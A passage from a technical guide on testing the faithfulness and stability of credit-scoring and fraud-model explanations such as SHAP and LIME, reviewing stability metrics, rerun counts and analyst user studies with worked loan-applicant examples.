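| Both use positive SHAP values | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| Both use LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| Expected by chance | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The chance figures assume that every input is equally likely to appear. Some of the disagreement was between near-duplicate inputs, such as different measures of delinquency. When the researchers sorted inputs into 14 broad types, agreement on the larger models rose to 2.25 for positive SHAP values and 1.51 for LIME. But broad types also make chance agreement more likely, and the white paper doesn't report how much to expect. Its figures for an even coarser grouping, by loan product, contain an error. The average for all pairs implies that a SHAP tool and a LIME tool share 4.3 reasons, but each tool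 gives only four.

Switching models also changed the reasons. With positive SHAP values, the boosted model and the larger neural network shared 30% of reasons for the same applicant, while two tools using these values to explain the same model shared 45%. For LIME, the figures were 11% between models and 8% between tools, so switching LIME tools changed the reasons at least as much as switching models. A lender would struggle to defend reasons that depend on which version of LIME it installed, though it could defend reasons that differ between models.

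FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) drew two main lessons for policy: lenders can evaluate explainers without ground truth, and no single tool is best for every regulatory task. The CFPB has since withdrawn its 2022 circular, which told lenders to validate the accuracy of the methods behind their notices, so lenders now have less official guidance on checking the reasons they give. In research, AXE has turned the comparison with similar applicants into a general-purpose test.

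### What agreement is worth

Blattner and Spiess found that the tools that did well on faithfulness also tended to agree. Agreement alone is weak evidence that tools are faithful, because the four best tools all used positive SHAP values and would probably have agreed fairly often even if SHAP had been misleading. If all four had compared our 40-year-old borrower with the strongest possible applicant, for example, they could all have listed being under 52 as a reason for refusal. If a lender deliberately altered its model to make SHAP misleading, all four tools might give misleading explanations.

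Disagreement doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong either. For the applicant with four adverse factors, the Shapley and one-at-a-time explanations give entirely different top two reasons, yet each is exactly right about the quantity it reports. US rules also allow lenders to use different methods for choosing reasons, so two accurate notices could differ.

Disagreement is more worrying when two tools are supposed to calculate the same thing. Before comparing them, an evaluator should check that they explain the same output, use the same reference profile, treat absent inputs alike and select reasons by the same rule. If all of these match and the results still differ by more than a tie or rounding could explain, at least one tool is inaccurate, and rerunning each with more samples may show which. If any of these don't match, more computation won't resolve the disagreement, and the evaluator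 has to decide which version suits the notice.

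## Testing stability under small changes to an application

An evaluator can also run one tool on two nearly identical applications and compare the explanations. If a borrower's card balance drops from $7,100 to $6,900 overnight, a completely different list of reasons would be hard to defend, unless the model really does treat the two balances differently. The test has four steps:

1. Make a small, realistic change to the application.
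2. Run the model on both versions and explain both scores, using the same explainer, settings and random seed.
3. Measure how far apart the two explanations are.
4. Repeat with other changes and other applicants.

### Making a realistic change

The change should resemble the errors and fluctuations in real records. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, mention rounded incomes and inquiry counts that lag by one. But their experiments add random noise of 3% to the numerical inputs, which is too small to change two inquiries to three. They do not change the categorical inputs, so 13 of the 20 inputs in German Credit stay fixed. Their algorithm also standardises the inputs before adding the noise, so the 3% applies to the applicant's distance from the average, and a nearly average income hardly changes.

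R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), model-risk staff at Wells Fargo, describe a more careful method in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They designed it to test scores, but the same altered records can test explanations. They scale the noise to each input's standard deviation, so that incomes and counts move by comparable amounts, and they round counts to whole numbers. Rounding removes any noise below 0.5, so counts need more noise. They are reluctant to change categories, because moving an account from one delinquency status to another isn't a small change. When they have to, they allow only combinations that occur in the training data.

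Moving correlated inputs together changed a boosted model's output by 0.521 on average on Taiwanese credit-card data, against 0.456 when each input moved independently, so independent noise can make a model look steadier than it is. The 2024 paper *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* also includes an illustration in which even small random noise pushes records outside the region the data occupy.

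For a loan application, I would change income by a few percent and counts by one, then recalculate every ratio that depends on them.

 

### Measuring how far the explanation moved

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the local Lipschitz estimate. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the application and takes the worst case:

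L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

φ(x) is the list of attributions for application x, x′ is an altered application, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance (square the differences, add them up and take the square root). Lower values mean more stability. For categorical data, they take x′ only from real records close to x. No particular value counts as good, so the estimate is mainly useful for comparing explainers on the same data.

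Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this ignores what the model does. They measure the percentage change in the attributions and divide it by one of three things. Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the inputs. Relative output stability uses the change in the model's output:

ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max( |s(x) − s(x′)|, ε )

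Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability uses the change in a neural network's internal layers because a model can reach the same prediction through different internal computations. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

If the reader will see only a list of reasons, the evaluator can use feature agreement, just as when comparing two explainers. Rank correlation compares the whole order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Văduva and colleagues' index, CIES, compares amounts but gives the input ranked r a weight w proportional to 1/r:

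CIES(x) = max( 0, 1 − average over x′ of Σ wᵢ|φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)| / Σ wᵢ|φᵢ(x)| )

A score of 1 means that nothing changed.

### When utilisation crosses 70%

Suppose the model for the refused applicant with four adverse factors counts utilisation as high above 70%, and the applicant's utilisation falls from 71% to 69%. The joint effect of high utilisation and short history disappears, so the log-odds above the reference fall from 9.5 to 5.5. The Shapley values for history and utilisation each fall from 2 to 0, while their one-at-a-time figures each fall from 4 to 0. Under both methods, delinquency stays at 3 and inquiries at 2.5.

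| Measure | Shapley | One-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance (lower is more stable) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Distance divided by the change in utilisation, 0.02 (lower) | 141 | 283 |
| Relative input stability (lower) | 50 | 50 |
| Relative output stability (lower) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Agreement on the top two (higher) | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation (higher) | 1.00 | −0.78 |
| CIES (higher) | 0.78 | 0.21 |

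The top two reasons are perfectly stable in the Shapley explanation and completely unstable in the other, though both explanations describe the same model exactly. The relative measures can't distinguish between them. Perfect agreement also does little to help the applicant, whose notice would cite the delinquency and the inquiries on both days without mentioning that two points of utilisation were worth 4 of the 9.5.

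The Lipschitz figure also depends on the units and the size of the step. Measuring utilisation in percentage points changes the figure from 141 to 1.41, while keeping the original units and stepping from 70.1% to 69.9% changes it from 141 to 1,414. Boosted trees are made of thresholds like the one at 70%, so their worst case mostly reflects the smallest step the evaluator tried. Relative stability uses the percentage change in utilisation's attribution, which requires dividing by zero when the starting point is the 69% application.

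Published comparisons also give mixed results. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), SHAP was the most stable explainer by the local Lipschitz measure, but a method called LPI scored best on measures that used the top five features. LIME was the least stable but the most accurate by two measures of similarity. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) excluded SHAP and LIME because their average stability on a neural network, including on HELOC, fell below its threshold of 0.50. Văduva and colleagues reported stability scores of 0.89 to 0.97 for SHAP on German Credit. These last two studies used different models and measures, so neither result refutes the other.

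### Stable explanations need a stable model

A faithful explanation had to change when utilisation fell to 69%, because the original Shapley values add up to 9.5 and the applicant was now only 5.5 above the reference. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates the general point with a decision tree that splits at 3. Inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features.

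*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no SHAP value moves by more than its own tolerance εᵢ within some region, the model's output can't move by more than ε₁ + … + ε_d there. This follows because the SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the output. Our applicant's score moved by 4, so at least one of the four attributions must have moved by more than 0.5, since four changes of 0.5 or less could move the score by at most 2.

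However, attributions can change even when the score doesn't. For example, a model might add 3 to the score for a delinquency when utilisation is 70% or less, and 3 for recent inquiries when it is higher. An applicant with both problems scores 3 on either side of the threshold. But compared with a reference that has low utilisation and neither problem, the delinquency gets all 3 at 69%, while at 71% the delinquency and the inquiries get 1.5 each. Relative output stability would indicate extreme instability because the score hasn't changed, even though the model now bases that score on the inquiries instead of the delinquency.

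In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove stability guarantees for SHAP and other explainers. The guarantees get stronger as the model becomes more likely to be locally smooth. The switching model is smooth for the applicant with both problems, but SHAP also runs it on a record with only the delinquency, and that record's score drops from 3 to 0 at the threshold.

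Advice to applicants can be unstable for the same reason. Suppose both applicants clear the delinquency, and the cutoff is 3.5 above the reference, as before. The applicant with 69% utilisation is then approved, at 2.5 above the reference, but the one with 71% is still refused, at 6.5. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable around the input if the same change works for everyone in a region around the applicant.

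Whether an explanation should be steadier than the model depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the parts that stay the same. A US credit refusal notice is closer to the debugging case because it must give the lender's actual reasons.

When a small change to an application produces a large change in the explanation, the evaluator should check the model first. R and colleagues suggest plotting the score against the input to see whether a sharp change is expected, and checking whether the score moves in a consistent direction. A validator might reasonably decide that a two-point change in utilisation shouldn't shift the log-odds by 4, but the remedy is then to change the model. The explainer is more likely to be at fault when the model's output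 barely changes. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's examples, the explanation changed dramatically although the image classifier's confidence only moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

### How a useless explanation can pass

An explainer that gave every applicant the attributions (2, 2, 3, 2.5) would get a perfect score on every distance measure above, but it would be wrong about most applicants. For the applicant with 69% utilisation, it would predict that resetting utilisation lowers the log-odds by 2, when the reset doesn't change them.

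Smoothing an explanation is a less obvious way to make it more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over noisy copies of a record, and a variant of LIME. For both, it proves an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant equal to the model's steepest slope divided by twice the width of the noise, so doubling the width halves the limit. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad was the most stable method in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, which included German Credit.

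Suppose we average the applicant's Shapley values over all utilisations within 10 percentage points of their own. History and utilisation then get 1.1 each at 71% utilisation and 0.9 each at 69%, and the distance between the two explanations falls from 2.83 to 0.28. But at 71% the two values now add up to 2.2, although the features' joint effect is 4, and at 69% they add up to 1.8, although the joint effect is zero.

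The evaluator should test the faithfulness of both explanations in each pair. If both are faithful, a large distance between them reflects how the model treats the two applications. If either is unfaithful, the explainer has a problem, even if the distance is small.

It also helps to know how much the explanation varies when the application stays the same. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, rerun an explainer 50 times on one record and measure how far the attributions of two inputs overlap:

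d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

p and q are the distributions of the two inputs' attributions over the reruns, and a distance of 1 means no overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top inputs that are all at least 0.9 apart from one another. If two reasons already trade places between reruns, a swap between two applications is no evidence that the change in the application mattered.

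For a refusal notice, k-stability leaves out the important comparison between the last reason listed and the first one omitted. History and utilisation tie at 2 for the original applicant, so the choice of third reason is arbitrary, yet an explainer with very little random variation would still be 3-stable. Conti and colleagues' group version suits a notice better because it compares every listed input with every omitted one. They acknowledge that arbitrary constants can also get a perfect k-stability score, as long as they differ.

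### Worst cases and applicants near the cutoff

As with faithfulness, averaging stability scores over applicants can hide complete failures. Văduva and colleagues found such failures using data on employees leaving a company. After they balanced the training data with synthetic records, a common treatment for rare outcomes, one boosted model's average stability score fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and individual scores ranged from 0 to 0.89. They recommend reporting the minimum and the percentiles as well as the average.

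Averaging over altered copies of a single application can also hide failures. Random noise of 3% would take the applicant's utilisation from 71% to below 70% about a third of the time. The one-at-a-time explanation would then have an average CIES of about 0.75, although every drop below 70% replaces both of its top reasons. Using a maximum instead of an average would reveal this, but only if the evaluator tries enough copies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 model explanations per search for most methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP, so they may have missed worse cases for those two.

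Applicants near the approval cutoff need separate treatment because a small change to an application can reverse the decision. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) says that tests of this type keep only altered inputs that receive the same or nearly the same prediction. If the lender's cutoff were 6 instead of 3.5, the model would approve the 69% application, and a test that requires the same decision would discard it and record no instability. A report should give the share of altered applications that received a different decision, then the stability of the explanations for the rest.

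### Stability by demographic group

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, began the study of whether explanations are worse for some groups than others. To measure stability, they added noise to each record, summed the absolute changes in the attributions, and compared the groups' averages over five random splits of the data. They found significant gaps in 5 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and explainer. On German Credit, only one of the 12 combinations, the plain gradient on a logistic regression, had such a gap between men and women.

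Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests at the 5% level. But five splits are too few to detect modest gaps, so the other 31 results don't show that the groups were treated equally. A gap can also arise without unfair treatment, because the gradient of a logistic regression's probability changes faster at some levels of risk than at others. A lender should therefore compare men and women with similar scores.

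Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, compare explanations across groups with a measure called Counterfactual Explanation Consistency. They match each applicant to the most similar real applicant from the other group who had the same recorded outcome. They then compute integrated gradients for both from the same reference profile, scale each attribution vector to length 1, and halve the distance between the two vectors. The result ranges from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for opposite ones. An ordinary neural network averaged 0.559 between men and women on German Credit, and 0.360 between white and non-white applicants in 2024 US mortgage data. Training the network to reduce the measure lowered these figures to 0.208 and 0.159.

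Small differences between applications can also produce the high scores that Popoola and Sheppard interpret as hidden bias. For example, the Shapley values at 71% and 69% utilisation would score 0.31 without any demographic difference. Applications in the German Credit pairs can differ much more than these two, because the matching uses only seven inputs, such as loan amount, duration and age, and leaves out credit history and employment. An evaluator could check for this by also matching each applicant to someone from their own group. Only a cross-group score higher than the same-group score would suggest that the model treats the groups differently.

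The improvement from training also needs a closer look. In one variant, Popoola and Sheppard trained the network on German Credit only for accuracy and consistent explanations. The network had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.8235, and identical error rates for men and women. Approving every applicant would give the same F1 score, since 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good risks, and would also make the error rates identical.

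## Testing stability across reruns, samples and retrained models

An explanation can change even when the application stays the same. SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so a second run may give different reasons. Retraining the model may also change them. To find the cause, an evaluator should vary one thing at a time.

| Source of variation | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
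| Sampling inside the explainer | Random seed | Application, model, background data |
| Background data | The records that stand in for absent inputs | Application, model, seed |
| Sample of applicants | Which applicants the evaluator explains | Model, explainer settings |
| Retraining | The model's seed or training data | Application, background data, explainer seed |

The sample of applicants affects only summaries, such as a ranking of inputs by average importance. The other three factors can change the reasons given on an individual applicant's notice.

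### Sampling inside the explainer

Many SHAP explainers sample only some of the orders in which the inputs can be switched. For the refused applicant with four adverse factors, short history and high utilisation have a joint effect of 4, and whichever comes later in an order gets all of it. Over all orders each averages 2, less than delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5). If the explainer samples ten orders, there is a 34% chance that one of the two comes later at least seven times, so that it averages 2.8 or more and ranks above inquiries. With 100 orders, the chance that either ranks above inquiries is about 1%.

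A lender can fix the random seed so that every rerun gives the same explanation, but that explanation still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed. Exact methods for tree models avoid this source of variation.

LIME draws new altered copies of the application each time it runs, so its explanations can vary. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) introduces two measures of this variation for use in credit risk. Both require running LIME several times on the same applicant.

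VSI = average over pairs of runs (a, b) of |Fₐ ∩ F_b| / p

CSI = average over inputs j of [ share of pairs of runs whose intervals for j overlap ]

The variables stability index (VSI) compares the inputs that LIME selects in different runs. Fₐ is the set selected in run a, and p is the number of inputs in each explanation. The coefficients stability index (CSI) compares the coefficients. For each run that selected input j, it takes the 95% confidence interval, which is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Both indices range from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as percentages, and higher values mean greater stability.

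Suppose ten runs each select delinquency, inquiries and a third input, which is utilisation in six runs and history in four. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 21 match completely and 24 share two of the three inputs, so the VSI is 82%. This looks high even though the choice of the third input is close to a coin toss.

The CSI can be high even when LIME's coefficients are imprecise. If two independent estimates of the same coefficient have correct 95% intervals, those intervals overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are. When LIME draws too few copies, the intervals get wider but overlap just as often. A low CSI is therefore a serious warning, but a high one is reassuring only if the intervals are narrow.

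Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a boosted model trained on Italian loan applications, about 3% of them from bad payers. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, keeping seven of 20 inputs each time, so random lists would have a VSI of 35%. The explanations were consistent under one group of settings but not when the researchers deliberately chose a bad neighbourhood width and penalty. They warn that consistent explanations may still fit the model poorly. *OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up by three of them, looks for the most stable settings that still fit the model well near the applicant.

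### The background data

SHAP usually fills in absent inputs with values from a sample of real records, called the background data. Suppose the lender compares our refused applicant with a large pool of people, 20% of whom have high utilisation and none of whom have any other adverse factor. The short history accounts for the full 4 when compared with those 20%, and for 2 when compared with everyone else. Its average is 2.4, just below the 2.5 for inquiries. A random sample of 100 records has a 9% chance of including more than 25 with high utilisation, which would make history the second reason instead of inquiries. With 1,600 records, this practically never happens.

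Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often such changes occur. Their data included German Credit, with 16 inputs, and 45,000 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, with ten. They explained each held-out applicant five times, drawing 100 new background records for each run, and compared all ten pairs of runs. These are the results for a neural network designed for tabular data:

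| | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs name different top-three inputs | 28% | 49% |
| Two runs name a different leading input | 4% | 43% |
| The five runs don't all name the same leading input | 8% | 68% |

Every run used the same model and applicant. Rankings for high-confidence predictions were not reliably more stable, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they sometimes varied more than rankings for uncertain predictions.

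When Hwang and colleagues instead measured the straight-line distance between attributions, almost no pair of runs exceeded their threshold. They call this an illusion of stability. They are right that small changes in attributions can reorder the reasons, as in the example above, but their thresholds exaggerate the contrast between the two measures. Any change in the top three reasons counts as exceeding the threshold, whereas the threshold for distance comes from a model of random attributions and is about 12.5 percentage points of predicted risk for ten inputs. Few explanations could differ by that much in a dataset where only 6.7% of borrowers become seriously delinquent.

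They also warn that their design doesn't fully separate the effect of the background from that of the explainer's other sampling, but comparing the two datasets helps. The explainer, Kernel SHAP, evaluates groups of inputs. Give Me Some Credit has ten inputs, which form only 1,024 groups. Kernel SHAP could cover them all, so the variation on this dataset should come from the background. German Credit's 16 inputs form 65,536 groups, so Kernel SHAP had to sample them. Even with all 790 training records as the background, two runs disagreed on the top three inputs about 9–13% of the time for the two neural networks. The background was the same in both runs, so the sampled groups are the likely cause.

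More background records usually help. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 cut disagreement on the top three from 49% to 19%. A popular shortcut, K-means, replaces the background with a small set of representative records. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but 78–90% of the resulting explanations had a different top three from the one based on the full training data. The representative records amount to a different reference profile, so the explainer consistently made a slightly different comparison. A lender that has chosen its reference, such as applicants who narrowly passed, should use as many of those records as its computing resources allow.

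### The sample of applicants, and how to read Kendall's W

A model validator often wants one ranking of inputs for the whole portfolio, which usually means averaging absolute attributions over a sample of customers. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, tested how much such rankings depend on the sample. They drew 30 subsamples of 200 online card transactions, ranked the inputs in each, and measured agreement with Kendall's W:

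W = 12S / [ m²(n³ − n) ]

For m rankings of n inputs, S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's total rank across the rankings and the average total. W is 1 if every ranking is the same and averages 1/m for random rankings. W is easier to interpret when converted to the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings, which is (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

| Model | Explainer | W | Average correlation |
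|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | TreeExplainer | 0.9912 | 0.99 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | DeepExplainer | 0.4962 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | GradientExplainer | 0.5092 | 0.49 |
| Graph neural network | KernelExplainer | 1.0000 | 1.00 |

The XGBoost result means that 200 transactions were enough to reproduce almost the same overall ranking, but the most important inputs may still have changed places. If the top two of ten inputs swap places in half of the rankings and the others never move, W is 0.994, which is higher than XGBoost's score. With the 431 inputs in the fraud data, W would still round to 1.000 if the top four appeared in a random order every time and the rest stayed fixed.

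W also doesn't measure the stability of an individual customer's explanation here, because each ranking is an average over 200 transactions. Only about seven of those would be fraudulent, so even a stable ranking may mainly describe legitimate purchases. A bank that wants to know whether one flagged customer's explanation is stable has to rerun the explainer on that customer.

Uddin and Aziz treat a W above 0.7 as suitable for regulatory documentation, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything lower as a reason for caution. They set these cut-offs themselves and cite no regulator for them. They also apply them inconsistently, labelling the Transformer's 0.5092 as low although it falls in their moderate range. The 2011 guidance they tie the cut-offs to is no longer in force.

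The low scores for the LSTM and the Transformer may partly reflect their explainers. TreeExplainer computes exact Shapley values, whereas the other explainers approximate them. When Uddin and Aziz also applied KernelExplainer to the LSTM, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.49 with DeepExplainer's. Rerunning DeepExplainer on the same 200 transactions would show how much of the variation comes from the explainer, and larger subsamples would show whether 200 was too few.

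The graph model's perfect score concerns different inputs. The graph network first compresses each transaction and its neighbours into 64 numbers (embedding dimensions), and a second network turns these into a fraud score. Uddin and Aziz applied the explainer only to the second network. The score therefore means that the 64 dimensions kept practically the same order of importance, but knowing that dimension 17 matters most, for example, is of little use to an analyst. Uddin and Aziz acknowledge that the result doesn't show stability across the original inputs. A validator should also check that the 30 subsamples really differed, because with 64 dimensions, W can round to 1.0000 only if no more than a couple of neighbouring dimensions regularly swap ranks.

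### Retraining the model

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on the Taiwanese credit-card data, changing only the random seed. The models predicted about equally well, and their overall SHAP rankings agreed closely (W = 0.9775). The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. But an indicator for customers who were using revolving credit in August 2005 had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st of 79.

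Some of the agreement is trivial. The input that always ranked last indicated whether a customer was eight months behind in April 2005. This was true of only two of the 30,000 customers, so the input could never matter much on average, though it might be the main reason for refusing either of those two. Lin and Wang also report that W was significantly different from random ordering, but this is a very weak test that the LSTM's rankings would easily pass.

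Measuring stability on a shorter list of inputs can reverse a comparison between models. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of training seeds. Across all 47 inputs, a linear model had the most stable ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92 against 0.76–0.79 for tree models. But for the top five inputs, the tree models were the most stable. Lenders should therefore measure stability, like faithfulness, on as many inputs as their notices list.

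Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this variation is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. If two inputs carry the same information, training can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same across these models must be unfaithful to some of them, unless it declares a tie. Their example is income and the debt-to-income ratio, which they say could each come first in about half of 20 retrained models. Strongly correlated inputs can swap places often, but an even split requires interchangeable inputs, which these two are not.

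Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance of each input over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This suits a validator who wants to know what models of this type generally rely on, but not a refusal notice, which has to explain the result from the one model the lender used. If the lender instead scores applicants with the average of all 25 models, the average of the models' signed Shapley values explains that score exactly, provided they all use the same reference.

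Hwang and colleagues tested whether the explainer or the model contributes more variation to explanations. They changed the explainer's seed while keeping the trained model, then changed the model's training seed while keeping the explainer's settings. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, including German Credit, while the explainer caused more on the larger ones, including Give Me Some Credit. A lender with plenty of data may therefore gain more from a larger background sample than from a more stable model, but it should run both tests because the pattern also varied with the type of model.

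### When defaults and frauds are rare

Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, studied UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. They made defaults progressively rarer in the data and found that LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable. They found similar results on two public credit datasets.

Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended this work to four public datasets and more types of model. They set the default rate in the training data at eight levels from 1% to 30%. At each level they drew 25 training samples, trained a model on each, and explained the same 300 applicants. They used two measures, both lower for more stable explanations:

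- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of an input's attribution across the 25 models divided by its mean, averaged over inputs.
- Sequential rank agreement is the variance of an input's rank across the models, averaged over the inputs that reached the top ten in at least one of them.

The first measure gives every input equal weight, so an unimportant input with a mean near zero can dominate it. The second avoids this by leaving out inputs that never rank highly.

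SHAP's coefficient of variation rose as defaults became rarer, especially when the default rate was below 5%. The rank measure generally rose too, but not steadily on two datasets. Models that weight each mistake by its cost to the lender had less stable attributions than ordinary models at every default rate, so a lender that adopts such a model should retest its explanations.

Ballegeer and colleagues kept the training samples the same size, so a lower default rate also meant fewer defaulters, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. On the South German credit data, a rate of 1% means about seven defaulters among 700 applicants, and any model trained on so few will be erratic. A large bank with the same rate might have thousands. On Give Me Some Credit, whose natural rate is 6.7%, SHAP's attributions also became less stable when the researchers raised the rate to 25% or more.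 Rebalancing the data is therefore not a safe fix, as Văduva and colleagues also found with their employee data. A fraud team should report the number of frauds in the training data as well as the percentage, and test stability at the rate it trains on.

### How many reruns to make and what to report

Hwang and colleagues used five runs, which can reveal serious instability but can't rule it out. Suppose every rerun gives an applicant the same list of reasons. The table shows the highest rate of different lists still compatible with this result at 95% confidence.

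| Identical runs | Different lists could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% of runs |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

A sensible plan is to run the explainer five times on a few hundred applicants, including enough who were refused or flagged, and then at least 59 times on a smaller random sample of those applicants. One run is enough if the explainer is exact and the background data is fixed. Retraining takes more computation, but 25 models, as in Ballegeer and colleagues' experiment, is a reasonable target.

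For an individual applicant, the report should give each input's median attribution, its range, and how often it made the list. Hwang and colleagues do this for a German Credit applicant whom the model considered a bad risk with 94% probability:

| Input | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
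| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

No input made the top three in at least four of the five runs. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three inputs that did. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of how often an input makes the top three. Three appearances in five runs are compatible with a true rate of 15% to 95%, while 60 appearances in 100 runs narrow the range to 50% to 70%. With 25 or more runs, the middle 90% of attributions is a better summary than the full range, which tends to widen as runs are added.

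That interval describes how much a single run can vary, so it is the right one for a lender whose notices rely on single runs. A lender that averages several runs should report a confidence interval for the average, which shrinks as runs are added. Caraker and colleagues' formula for the number of models to average works for reruns too:

M ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ²

Δ is the average gap between two inputs' attributions, σ is the standard deviation of that gap from run to run, and M is the number of runs needed to keep the chance of ranking the two wrongly to about 5%. For our refused applicant, the average attribution for inquiries is 0.5 higher than for short history. With ten sampled orders per run, σ is about 0.63, so averaging five runs is enough. The average gap between short history and utilisation is zero, so no number of runs can establish a ranking. The lender should record a tie and choose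 between them by a fixed rule.

For a whole portfolio, the main figure should be the share of applicants whose listed reasons changed, with a 95% interval calculated by resampling applicants and keeping all of each applicant's runs together. Five runs form ten pairs, but the pairs share runs, so treating them as ten independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

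## Testing explanations with fraud analysts

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still not help the analyst. An application-grounded study tests whether it helps by having real users do their real work with and without it. Both conditions must include the model's score. If analysts who see a score and an explanation outperform analysts who see neither, the score alone may account for the difference. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) finds that a trial of SHAP with five anaesthetists lacked this score-only comparison. Two experiments on fraud detection included it. Both used the same online retailer, fraud model and three professional analysts, but they reached different conclusions.

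### Adding information in stages

Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the earlier experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). The retailer's model, a type of random forest, handles clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to analysts. The three analysts reviewed 1,300 such transactions from the past, so the researchers already knew which were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data with both the score and an explanation.

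The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which credits each input with the changes in the prediction at the tree splits that use it. All three appeared on screen in the same format, a list of six inputs in plain language, with red for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
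|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 36% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 26% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. The evidence for both accuracy effects is weak. Jesus and colleagues used a significance threshold of 10%, whereas most researchers use 5%. The 11-point fall after the score appeared is significant at their threshold (p = 0.08) but not at the usual one. The gains from explanations, between 5.5 and 8.7 points, are not significant at either threshold. They chose sample sizes to detect differences of 15 points, so the study was likely to miss gains this small even if they were real.

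The sample was also unrealistic, because half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the analysts' normal work. Analysts who expect little fraud will approve most transactions, and these analysts missed at least 64% of the frauds in every condition. Approving most transactions when half are fraudulent is enough to keep accuracy close to 50%.

Jesus and colleagues also measured how often the analysts agreed with one another, and agreement fell sharply when the analysts saw the score. But the reported percentages are consistent with about ten shared transactions in each of the first two stages and thirteen for each explainer, which is far too few to conclude anything.

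### Making the experiment more like the job

Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with new transactions for each analyst. They made these changes:

- They kept the real fraud rate of 15%.
- Analysts could escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Each condition, or arm, had 500 transactions.
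- Analysts answered the same questions about their confidence in every arm. Previously, they had answered questions only about the explanations.
- Two new arms showed placebo explanations.
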